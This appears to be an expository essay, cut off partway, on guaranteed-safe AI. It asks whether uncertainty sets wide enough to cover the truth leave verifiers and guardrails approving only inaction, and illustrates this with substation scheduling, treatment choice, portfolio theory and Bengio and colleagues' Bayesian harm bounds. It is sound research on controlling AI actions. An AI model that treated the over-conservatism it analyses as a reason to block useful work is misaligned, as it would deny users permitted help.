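# Large uncertainty sets and do-nothing solutions in guaranteed-safe AI

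## World models, uncertainty sets and the argument that they lead to inaction

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when there is a checkable mathematical argument that its actions are acceptably safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common structure. The paper criticises present practice for relying on testing. Testers can find unsafe behaviour, but finding none is only weak evidence that the system is safe on inputs they did not try. Users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Regulators require more than this for aircraft and nuclear plants, and the paper argues that powerful AI should meet at least as high a standard, with a quantitative guarantee such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

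Such a bound has to hold in the real world, which nobody can describe exactly. The proposals therefore require safety across a range of possible descriptions. As the range widens, fewer actions meet this requirement, and eventually doing nothing may be the only one that does. Critics and defenders disagree about whether any serious use of the method would have this result.

### The three components

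A guaranteed-safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. Where feasible, the model should be cautious and allow for more outcomes than can really occur.

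Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a small change to an image leaves its label unchanged. Harm comes from an output's effects on the world, so a specification about harm needs a model of those effects.

Scheduling a power grid is a useful case because people have proposed it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists real-time power dispatch as a candidate application. ARIA later funded SAGEflex, a project on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn local decisions that work together. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the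 lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this technique.

For such a scheduler, the world model would describe the power network, the generators, the weather and how households respond to prices. The specification might require the probability of a blackout over the next day to stay below one in ten thousand. The verifier would examine a proposed schedule, or the neural network that produces schedules, and either certify that the bound holds or withhold approval.

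This is still only a prospect. By May 2026, when Ammann rewrote the programme thesis under the same title, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm, moved its £18 million to mathematical tools and chosen cybersecurity as the first area of application. Grid balancing stayed on the longer list of applications. Ammann warned that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and put more hope in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check.

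### Why one world model is not enough

A safety proof shows only that a system is safe in the model. If the model of the grid leaves out the thousands of cars that start charging at once when a tariff drops at midnight, the verifier can produce a correct proof for a schedule that overloads a substation.

In machine learning, "world model" often means, more loosely, a learned simulator that a system uses to plan. Better prediction helps, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the literature on the safety of such simulators, concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish their safety, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, execution or feedback. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the uncertainty bounds and operating assumptions that any safety claim about, say, an autonomous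 car depends on are often not part of the learned model.

Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose defining a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what that person will do. The verifier must then check the specification against every combination of these behaviours. For the grid, the verifier would have to certify a schedule against every charging pattern in the set, without estimating which is most likely.

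### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

There are two ways to handle several candidate models at once, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same action.

Under Bayesian uncertainty, the modeller assigns a probability to each candidate and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Tomorrow's electricity demand can reasonably be treated this way, given years of records and a weather forecast. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the modeller assigns no single probability distribution. *'We simply do not know'*, an essay on the idea, focuses on cases where people can define the outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. How households will respond to a kind of tariff that no one has ever offered might be such a case.

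Whether a schedule passes can depend on whether we average over models or require safety under each one. In an invented example, the specification allows a harm probability of at most 10 in 100,000, and a schedule causes harm with probability 1 in 100,000 under model A and 5 in 100 under model B. A Bayesian who gives A a probability of 99.9% and B the remaining 0.1% gets an average of about 6 in 100,000, so the schedule passes. If there is no defensible probability for B, the average can't be calculated. The cautious rule is then to require safety under both models, and the schedule fails because its harm probability under B is 500 times the limit.

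Real problems mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Each candidate model may assign probabilities to outcomes even when there are no probabilities for which candidate is right. Dalrymple wanted a single mathematical framework that represents both, and Ammann kept that aim in the 2026 thesis. In the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set has only one member, the model is purely probabilistic.

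### From a set of models to a robust constraint

The mathematics of "safe under every model in the set" is older than the AI proposals. It comes from robust optimisation, a field that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, surveyed. There the decision-maker looks for a solution that stays feasible whatever values the unknown parameters take within a given set, the uncertainty set. For an AI system, the uncertainty set U is the collection of world models under which the safety claim must hold. Write P_m(harm | a) for the probability of harm if the system takes action a and model m is true, and δ for the largest acceptable probability. The safety specification then becomes a robust constraint:

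P_m(harm | a) ≤ δ for every model m in U.

The actions that satisfy the constraint form the admissible set. Dalrymple prefers guarantees that, for all plausible initial conditions of the deployment environment, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p%.

In a toy version of the grid problem, an operator must commit to an amount of generation in advance, and the grid can cope with generation up to 50 megawatts above or below demand. If demand is certain to be 1,000 megawatts, any commitment from 950 to 1,050 is admissible. If demand could be anywhere from 970 to 1,030, a commitment has to work at both ends of that range, so only 980 to 1,020 is admissible. If the range of possible demand is wider than 100 megawatts, no commitment is admissible.

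Adding models to U can remove actions from the admissible set but never add any, because each new model is one more condition an action must meet. Bertsimas and colleagues give an equivalent rule of thumb for investors, which is that guarding against a larger set of market returns lowers both the expected return and the chance of a loss.

The operator gives up options to get coverage, which means that the uncertainty set U contains the true world. With coverage, an action that is safe under every model in U is safe in reality. Often designers can claim coverage only with some probability, and that probability limits the whole guarantee. If δ is 0.01% and the designers are 99% confident that U contains the true world, the overall bound on the probability of harm is about 1.01%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the set, so a tighter proof would barely lower it.

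Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for systems that run over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per hour, this bound falls to 37% after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Designers who want a strong guarantee therefore have a reason to keep enlarging the uncertainty set.

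### The argument

The charge that guaranteed-safe AI leads to inaction can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A guarantee means something for the real world only if the uncertainty set covers the truth.
2. In open-ended domains, a set that covers the truth is very large.
3. Under a very large set, the only admissible actions are inaction and outputs of almost no use.
4. So in open-ended domains, the system is either unguaranteed or useless.

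Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. An action certified under the wrong models may still be harmless, but the proof is no reason to expect that.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and how well it holds depends on the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. The top approach uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in "the entire set of all possible worlds". They think this may suit sensors but say such rigour is unavailable for social phenomena. The next approach uses models verified as sound abstractions of physical law, which are simplified descriptions that never rule out anything the physics allows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction, describes such models as still challenging to construct.

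The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which requires more than a large U. The admissible set shrinks as U grows, but it loses every useful action only if U contains, for each one, at least one model under which that action is too dangerous. A huge set whose models disagree only about irrelevant matters would exclude nothing.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example where the condition would hold. An AI writes software, and the world model is too crude to distinguish safe code from code that hides a zero-day, a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Any program might then be an attack, and "we'd never be able to run any code". On this view, conservatism helps little, and most of the work is in predicting the world well.

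The way people write specifications partly explains why inaction would still be allowed when every other action is ruled out. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. An AI that does nothing meets that condition under every model, since no one can be both harmed and unharmed by the same inaction. Doing nothing doesn't automatically satisfy a specification that simply forbids blackouts, as the example of the operator with no admissible commitment shows.

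Large uncertainty sets can also lead to a useless safety bound instead of a do-nothing solution. For example, a proof that the probability of harm is at most 1 is sound but gives no assurance of safety. In a discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a forum post, one participant maintains that a verifier can find sound probability bounds in finite time even for very rich models, but concedes that the bounds "might not be tight enough to justify confidence".

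### Where the replies aim

Some defenders accept the conclusion of the four-step argument but deny that it matters. They argue that if the default action (whatever the system does when nothing else is certified) is safe, then a system that often falls back on it is disappointing but tolerable. Refusing to answer a question is usually a safe default. The claim fails if the default is unsafe, or if it is safe but means giving up too much. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that no one can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup controller that brings the system to a safe state.

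Other replies dispute one of the premises. One reply to premise 1 is that a designer can accept a weaker guarantee, in which the set contains the truth only with a stated probability or only for a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. The set then has to contain the truth only until the monitor raises an alarm, though the alarm must come early enough to act on.

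A designer can respond to premise 2 by narrowing the domain. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour phenomena that science already understands and that are not dominated by sensitivity to initial conditions. In a paper with Skalse and others, he makes a bolder argument against the same premise. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they reason that if the world is predictable enough for that, it is predictable enough for an adequate world model.

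Robust optimisation and learning theory both offer replies to premise 3. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that robust solutions "need not be overly conservative" if the modeller chooses the shape of the uncertainty set carefully. A system may also be able to postpone part of its decision until some of the uncertainty is resolved, shrink the set by learning, or refer a doubtful case to a trusted human.

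One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues does not dispute any of the three premises. They say that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes those assumptions explicit. If they are right, a critic who accepts the conclusion still has to show that some other approach could give the missing assurance.

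## What happens to the admissible actions as the set grows

Premise 3 holds that under a very large uncertainty set, the only admissible actions are inaction and outputs of almost no use. Part of this is a theorem. Write A(U) for the admissible set under an uncertainty set U, and let V be a larger set that contains every model in U. The proof takes two lines:

If action a is in A(V), then P_m(harm | a) ≤ δ for every m in V, and therefore for every m in U.

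So a is also in A(U), which means that A(V) lies inside A(U).

The proof assumes that the available actions, the specification and the limit δ stay the same. It also follows that the usefulness of the best admissible action can't rise. The proof doesn't establish how fast the admissible set shrinks or where it stops shrinking. Premise 3 is a claim about where it stops.

The number of models in a set is a poor guide to how many actions the set rules out. Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 5%, and an action has a 2% chance of causing harm under one model and a 4% chance under another. Any mixture of the two models gives a chance between 2% and 4%, so the designer could add all of these mixtures, of which there are infinitely many, and the action would still be admissible. Adding a single model that gives a 6% chance would rule the action out.

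### Charging cars through one substation

A small example makes it possible to calculate where the shrinking ends. A scheduler decides how many of a district's 1,000 electric cars to charge tonight. All the power runs through one substation, whose transformer must not overheat. The scheduler picks an intensity x, where 0 means charging no cars and 1 means charging all of them. Harm is the amount by which the transformer exceeds its forecast temperature, in units chosen so that the limit is 1. Charging contributes θx. Everything else, such as the weather and people's cooking, contributes d, which is negative on a mild evening with little demand. The safety specification is

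θx + d ≤ 1.

The designer's best guess is that θ = 1 and d = 0, in which case the scheduler may charge every car. But the designer knows θ only to within r of 1 and d only to within ρ of 0, so the uncertainty set contains every pair of values in those ranges. Since x is never negative, the worst pair is θ = 1 + r and d = ρ. The robust constraint becomes

(1 + r)x + ρ ≤ 1, or x ≤ (1 − ρ)/(1 + r).

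With r = 0.5, the scheduler may charge up to 666 cars if ρ is 0, up to 333 if ρ is 0.5, and none if ρ is 1. At ρ = 1.2 the bound is negative, so even x = 0 is inadmissible, because the transformer might overheat with every car unplugged. Both r and ρ tend to grow with the length of the forecast, since errors compound.

A different specification limits only the heat that charging itself adds, so that θx ≤ 1. The limit on x then no longer depends on ρ, and x can be at most 1/(1 + r). Charging no cars always satisfies this specification. As r grows, the maximum permitted intensity approaches 0 but stays positive. Whether a system should also be held responsible for background harm is a separate question about the specification's purpose.

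| r | ρ | Largest x if all heat counts | Largest x if only heat from charging counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | no admissible x | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

For r above 1, the range includes negative values of θ, which would mean that charging cools the transformer. This makes no physical sense, but it doesn't change the bounds, which depend only on the upper end of each range.

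### Five ways the shrinking can end

Qian, Wang and Wen (2015) say in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* that a very large uncertainty set makes decisions very robust but sometimes too conservative to be useful in practice. "Too conservative" can refer to five different outcomes, some of them much less safe than "the system does nothing" suggests.

At ρ = 1.2, when all heat counts, there is no admissible action. The same can happen when choosing a portfolio. Swain and Ojha (2023), in *Feasibility Conditions of Robust Portfolio Solutions under Single and Combined Uncertainties*, study an investor who must put all of her money into risky assets, can't sell short, and requires some minimum expected return. They note that solutions are often infeasible in the worst case, and they derive tests for whether a given portfolio remains feasible. If she requires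 4% and the expected returns of all the assets could be as low as 3% at once, then the expected return of any portfolio could be 3% too, so none is guaranteed to meet her requirement.

The investor would still have an admissible choice if she could hold cash and accept a lower return. In an example that Bertsimas and colleagues use, the investor can hold cash with a known return, and the portfolio only has to avoid losing money under every return in the set. Holding only cash meets that constraint however large the set of stock returns becomes, as long as cash itself doesn't lose money. More generally, there is always an admissible action if one option has an acceptable outcome that doesn't depend on the uncertain quantities.

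An empty admissible set is not a safe result. If the verifier approves no schedule, the operator must still either act or leave the substation as it is tonight, and the verifier's output gives no reason to prefer one course to another.

In the substation example, the default is the only admissible action when ρ is exactly 1. Critics usually have this outcome in mind, but it occurs only at that value. If ρ is slightly lower, the scheduler may also charge a few cars, and if it is slightly higher, no action is admissible, not even the default. Under the specification that counts only the heat from charging, the default is never the only admissible action at any finite r, because the scheduler can always lower the intensity further.

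If actions are available only in large steps, the default is the only admissible action over a wide range of uncertainty. For example, when the scheduler can only switch on chargers in blocks of 250 cars, the smallest intensity above zero is 0.25. Once r exceeds 3, one block could break the limit, so only x = 0 remains. A fixed risk from acting at all has the same effect. If a program may hide a backdoor, running it for a few seconds instead of an hour does little to make it safe.

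With r = 99, the scheduler may charge ten cars out of 1,000. This is the near-useless case, and it is easy to miss because the schedule still has a valid certificate. Anyone who judges the method by how often it issues certificates would count the night as a success. If running the scheduler costs more than charging ten cars is worth, the operator would do better with the default.

A designer who finds no admissible action may raise the limit. With r = 0.5 and ρ = 1.2, raising it from 1 to 2 lets the scheduler charge 533 cars, but allows twice the excess temperature that the engineers originally accepted. If a cut-out switches the transformer off at 3 units, the temperature can never go higher, so with the limit set at 3, every schedule passes under every model. The guarantee is then true but vacuous because, unlike a limit that forces the system to do nothing, it allows any action.

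The last outcome arises when a system has no fixed limit and instead picks the action with the least bad worst case, which Qian and colleagues write as minimising the maximum loss over the uncertainty set. For the substation, the worst-case temperature is (1 + r)x + ρ, until the cut-out caps it at 3. When ρ is 2.5, charging no cars is best, with a worst case of 2.5. Once ρ reaches 3, every intensity has a worst case of 3. If the software then breaks ties by the number of cars it can charge, it will charge all 1,000 on the night when the model of the network is worst. Under a robust constraint with a limit of 1, the same uncertainty set would have ruled out every schedule.

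### The planner who ignores a trial

Economists have proved exact results about what worst-case reasoning recommends, and some closely resemble premise 3. The best known is about a planner deciding whether to replace a familiar policy with a new one.

Consider a health service whose standard treatment cures 50% of patients, a figure doctors have confirmed over many years. The cure rate of a new treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%. In a trial, 900 of 1,000 patients recover on it. Should the service switch?

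Under the maximin criterion, which picks the option with the best worst case, the service should not switch, even if all 1,000 patients had recovered. Maximin compares whole decision rules before the data arrive. Under the rule "switch if at least 900 recover", a treatment with a true cure rate of 49% could still produce 900 recoveries by an extremely unlikely fluke, and the service would then switch to a slightly worse treatment. The worst case of this rule is therefore very slightly below 50%. The worst case of "never switch" is exactly 50%, so maximin picks that rule instead.

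Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this result. They trace the complaint to Leonard Savage in 1951, and credit Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, with a similar finding for tests of an innovation. Their planner chooses what share of a population to expose to a new policy. The theorem requires that the new policy be no better than the status quo in at least one possible state of the world, and that the status quo's worst outcome within such states be as bad as its worst outcome over all states. In those states, any use of the new policy does no better than the status quo. No rule can therefore have a better worst case than the status quo, and the planner may as well ignore the data.

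If the status quo has a known, constant outcome, as in Manski's problem, the condition on its worst outcome holds automatically. The condition fails when the status quo is at its worst in exactly the states where acting would help. Suppose the scheduler can also draw power from car batteries to relieve the substation. If it does nothing, the excess temperature is 0 on an ordinary night and 3 during a surge in demand. If it intervenes, the figures are 0.2 and 1. Intervening is now the maximin choice, because it lowers the worst case from 3 to 1.

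If the planner knows as little about the old treatment as about the new one, maximin favors neither. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that all decision rules are then typically maximin. With two untested drugs, the worst case for any choice is that both cure nobody. This is the same kind of tie as at the substation, and it gives no reason for caution.

A safety specification usually comes with a tolerance, which limits how far the theorem applies to guaranteed-safe AI. For example, if the new treatment is worse than the standard one, the rule "switch if at least 550 of 1,000 recover" loses fewer than two cures per million patients on average, whatever the true cure rate. Maximin rules it out because of that tiny loss. A robust constraint that allowed an expected loss of one cure in 10,000 would permit it, and patients would gain a great deal if the treatment were good. With a true cure rate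 of 60%, the rule leads to a switch more than 99.9% of the time.

The planner's choice also depends on whether the designer fixes the uncertainty set before or after the trial. The planner who ignores the trial is using a set fixed beforehand. A designer could instead use the trial to narrow the set. After 900 recoveries in 1,000, a standard 95% confidence interval for the cure rate runs from about 88% to 92%, and the new treatment beats the old one at every value in that range.

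### Minimax regret

A worst-case criterion need not lead to inaction, even when acting could do either good or harm. Under minimax regret, an action's regret in each possible state is how far it falls short of the best action for that state. The planner picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Forgoing a good treatment therefore counts as a loss, just as adopting a bad one does.

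Maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices at the substation. Suppose charging all the cars is worth 1.2 on the same scale as the heat, so that the net value of intensity x is (1.2 − θ)x − d. With r = 0.5, the net value of charging every car, leaving d aside, lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Under maximin, the scheduler charges no cars, because each one might do more harm than good. Under minimax regret, it compares the greatest possible regret from charging too few cars, 0.7(1 − x), with the greatest possible regret from charging too many, 0.3x. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.7, so the scheduler charges 700 cars. The background term d doesn't affect regret because it is the same for every x.

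This follows a formula that Montiel Olea and colleagues attribute to Manski, for a planner who has no sampling error but knows only that the effect lies between a negative value L and a positive value H. The share to treat is H/(H − L).

Minimax regret also uses data. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, a government considers a policy that other countries have already tried. It assumes that the effects in two countries can differ by at most some multiple of how dissimilar the countries are. Under maximin, the government never adopts the policy, whatever the foreign results. Under minimax regret, it can use those results. If the effect in the most similar country can differ from the effect at home by less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the only optimal rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the foreign estimates is not negative.

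Beyond that point, there are infinitely many optimal rules, and for some results the ones described expose only a randomly selected share of the population. Two of these rules can recommend noticeably different shares from the same data. The government cannot narrow the choice by discarding rules that do worse than some other rule in every state, because there are no such rules.

In the numerical results of Manski's 2003 working paper, the usual reluctance to tailor treatments to patients' characteristics when data are limited was too conservative.

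Minimax regret is still a poor replacement for a safety constraint. With r = 1, it recommends an intensity of 0.6. If θ is 2, charging alone then produces an excess of 1.2, which is over the limit. The constraint on heat from charging would allow at most 500 cars. A designer can impose that constraint first and then use minimax regret to choose among the remaining intensities. The scheduler would then charge 300 cars, while maximin over the same range would still charge none. So part of the inaction blamed on large uncertainty sets comes from the rule for choosing within the admissible set, and a designer can change that rule without weakening the guarantee.

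### The investor who does not trade

In financial markets, inaction can be optimal over a range of conditions. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, consider an investor with a certain amount of wealth who can buy an asset, sell it short, or leave it alone, but can't put a single probability on what the asset will pay.

Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate the theorem and illustrate it with an example from Mukerji and Tallon. An asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one. The investor gives a weight of 0.4 to the good state and 0.3 to the bad one, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. In effect, she puts the probability of the good state between 0.4 and 0.7, so the expected payoff is between 1.8 and 2.4. She buys if the price is below 1.8, because she expects to gain even under the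 most pessimistic probability. She sells short if the price is above 2.4. At any price strictly in between, each trade loses on average under some probability in her set, so she does nothing.

An investor with a single probability would stay out of the market at exactly one price. *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), the working paper that preceded Dow and Werlang's article, shows that the range of prices at which an investor stays out widens as aversion to uncertainty increases. If the investor in the example assigned only 0.2 to the good state and 0.1 to the bad one, the range would run from 1.4 to 2.8. It would then include 1.5, a price at which the investor would have bought with the earlier probabilities.

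The result doesn't depend on fine details of the model. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that an investor who weighs outcomes in this general way has a no-trade interval if and only if her weights on any event and its opposite sum to at most 1, and extra wealth never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) uses a different way of weighing best and worst cases and also finds a range of prices at which not trading is optimal.

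Dow and Werlang's result only partly supports premise 3. The investor stays out because she can't tell whether a trade gains or loses on average, and a low enough price removes that doubt even if she remains very uncertain about how much the asset will pay. Similarly, if charging all the cars is worth 1.2 and the heat might do 1.5 worth of damage, a worst-case scheduler charges none. If charging them is worth 1.6, it charges as many as the safety limit allows, even though θ is just as uncertain.

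The investor's choice also depends on whether she starts with cash or the asset. If she already owned one unit of the asset, whose worst expected payoff is 1.8, she would sell it for 2.1, because the sale price is certain and higher. At the same price, an investor with only cash does nothing. Worst-case reasoning favours the option with the known outcome, which is not always doing nothing.

### Equal shares instead of inaction

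Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, study a case where no option has a known outcome. An investor must divide all of her money among N assets. She has a best guess about the joint distribution of their losses, and considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance κ of that guess. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. She picks the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk. As κ grows, that portfolio tends towards a share of 1/N in each asset.

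For the risk measures that Pflug and colleagues consider, the proof shows that the worst-case risk of a portfolio w has two parts:

risk under the best guess + Cκ‖w‖

Here C is a constant that depends on the risk measure, and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In the most familiar version, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if all the money is in one asset and about 0.32 if the investor splits it equally among ten. The investor mostly follows her best guess when κ is small, but when κ is large, the second term is much larger than the first and the least concentrated portfolio is the best choice.

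Suppose there are two assets, C is 1, and the estimated risks are 0.1 and 0.3. Putting everything into the less risky asset has a worst-case risk of 0.1 + κ. If the risk of an even split is the average of the two, its worst case is 0.2 + 0.71κ. The even split has the lower worst-case risk once κ exceeds about 0.34.

In a forum discussion of this result, readers asked why spreading the money is better than picking one asset at random if the assets are too ambiguous to tell apart. One reader suggested that it takes more movement to make several options bad than to make one bad, and the proof supports this. The distance κ limits the total movement, so a worst case can apply all of it to a single asset but must divide it to damage ten.

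The Effective Altruism Forum post *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* argues against paralysis under deep uncertainty. If keeping your money is as ambiguous as each of the alternatives, then "doing nothing" is one of N options and gets only a 1/N share. The post also concedes that if one option looks good and has little ambiguity, you might just pick that one.

If the investor has a cash account with a known return, her shares in the risky assets no longer have to sum to 1, so she can shrink the formula's Cκ‖w‖ term to zero by holding only cash. As κ grows, she moves out of the market altogether. The same formula leads to equal shares, rather than inaction, when every option is ambiguous.

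In the portfolio case, extreme ambiguity leads to equal shares, a policy that people actually use and that performs respectably. Pflug and colleagues cite a comparison by DeMiguel and colleagues in which none of several more sophisticated strategies consistently beat an equal split, because errors in estimating the inputs outweighed the gains from optimising. Pflug and colleagues don't recommend equal shares in general, and their results don't ensure that the portfolio tends to equal shares for every uncertainty set, such as those built with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, add that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately, in which case it makes little sense to treat everything about the assets as equally ambiguous.

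Equal shares give the lowest worst-case risk, but that risk still grows with κ. With ten assets, it rises by about 0.32C for every unit of κ, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. A verifier enforcing such a limit would approve the equal split while κ is small enough, but beyond that point it would approve no split at all.

### When inaction wins

Under a robust constraint, inaction is the only admissible action exactly when it meets the limit under every model in the set and every other action breaks the limit under at least one. For a system that ranks actions by their worst case, inaction is strictly best exactly when every other action has a worse worst case. In both cases, the outcome of inaction must be known, or at least have a tolerable worst case. If neither holds, a larger uncertainty set leads to an empty admissible set, a tie, bets spread evenly across the options, or a recommendation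 to act.

The condition on the other actions is easier to meet than it sounds, because each can be ruled out by a different model. In the portfolio problem, an investor can protect herself by spreading her money, since the uncertainty set limits how much can go wrong at once. A system that must choose one program to run can't spread its risk this way. To rule out every program, the set needs only one model per program in which that program is malicious.

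Uncertainty about the sign of an action's effect also has different consequences from uncertainty about its scale. If the action might do net harm, a worst-case planner that can do nothing without penalty will avoid even a small amount of it. If the only uncertainty is how much harm each unit of the action does, and the specification counts only harm that the system adds, the system can stay within the limit by doing less. It can't do this when the action is all-or-nothing or when starting it carries a fixed risk.

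So premise 3 holds for the programs that might hide a zero-day, since running only a small fraction of an attack doesn't make it acceptable. The premise fails for the substation if the specification counts only the heat from charging. In that case, the verifier would allow the scheduler to charge at least one car unless r exceeded 999, which would be an absurd level of uncertainty.

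## How large a set must be to contain the truth

The argument for inaction assumes that an uncertainty set has to be very large to contain the truth. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what this requires for one kind of system and measured the downside in a small game. Their system has a guardrail, a run-time check that rejects a proposed action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Since nobody knows the true probability, the guardrail needs an upper bound on it.

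### The most pessimistic member of the committee

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. In the same way, a schedule that was dangerous under one of two grid models passed when the risk was averaged over both. If the committee adopts its highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the risk, because one of the estimates is correct.

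If any theory in the set can rule out an action, a single far-fetched theory could block every action, so the set should exclude theories that the data have made implausible. In Bayesian terms, a theory's posterior probability, after some data arrive, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those data under the theory. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio had already proposed the resulting rule in a blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which suggests rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. The size of the set then depends on what counts as plausible.

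### When the data are independent draws

In the easiest case, the system sees independent samples from a single fixed distribution. The posterior probability of the true theory then converges to 1 if the theories form a countable list, the true theory is on it with a prior above zero, and no two theories make the same predictions about the data.

The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability that theory assigns to the action. Its estimate is the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

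By that point the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, so a rival can have a larger product only if it gives harm a higher probability. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 60% and predicts harm with probability 2%, while a rival has a posterior of 30% and predicts harm with probability 10%. The products are 1.2% and 3%, so the guardrail uses the rival's 10%, which errs on the safe side. Earlier on, the guardrail can underestimate the probability of harm. If the true theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts harm with probability 20%, while a rival has a posterior of 90% and predicts 5%, the guardrail uses the rival's 5%.

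With more data, the rival theories' products shrink towards zero, and the guardrail eventually uses the true theory's estimate for any action that carries some risk. Premise 2 therefore fails here, because the set eventually shrinks to a single theory. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. It also assumes that the data are independent draws, which an agent's data are not, since its actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic.

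### Data that an agent gathers for itself

Without independence, the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times the theory's prior probability. They compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a stock with no expected profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could profit on average by selling when it did. The posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of the prior.

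This leads to a first, weak bound, which holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

true harm probability ≤ largest value of (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability it gives, takes the largest product, and multiplies that by 20,480. Before any data arrive, each posterior is 1/1,024, so the bound is 20 times the highest harm probability that any theory gives. If any theory puts the risk above 5%, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. More data can make the bound worse. Once the posterior has settled on the true theory, the bound is 20,480 times the true risk, so an action with a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm gets a bound above 1.

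The guardrail can get a stronger bound by keeping a set of plausible theories and taking the highest harm probability within it. A number α between 0 and 1 controls the size of this set. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and includes a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. When α is 1, the set contains only the top theory, and lowering α adds less likely ones. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step, however long the system runs.

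With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. At the first step, even the last theory in the ranking has a posterior of about 0.001, so all 1,024 are in the set. If the designer chose α = 0.1 instead, the set would start with ten theories, picked arbitrarily because all 1,024 are tied. The true theory would have about a 1% chance of being among the ten.

### Ten arms and an explosion

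Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a game modelled on a slot machine with several arms. Theirs has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. The player can see the features but doesn't know which ones are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has on, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists of rewarded features is a theory.

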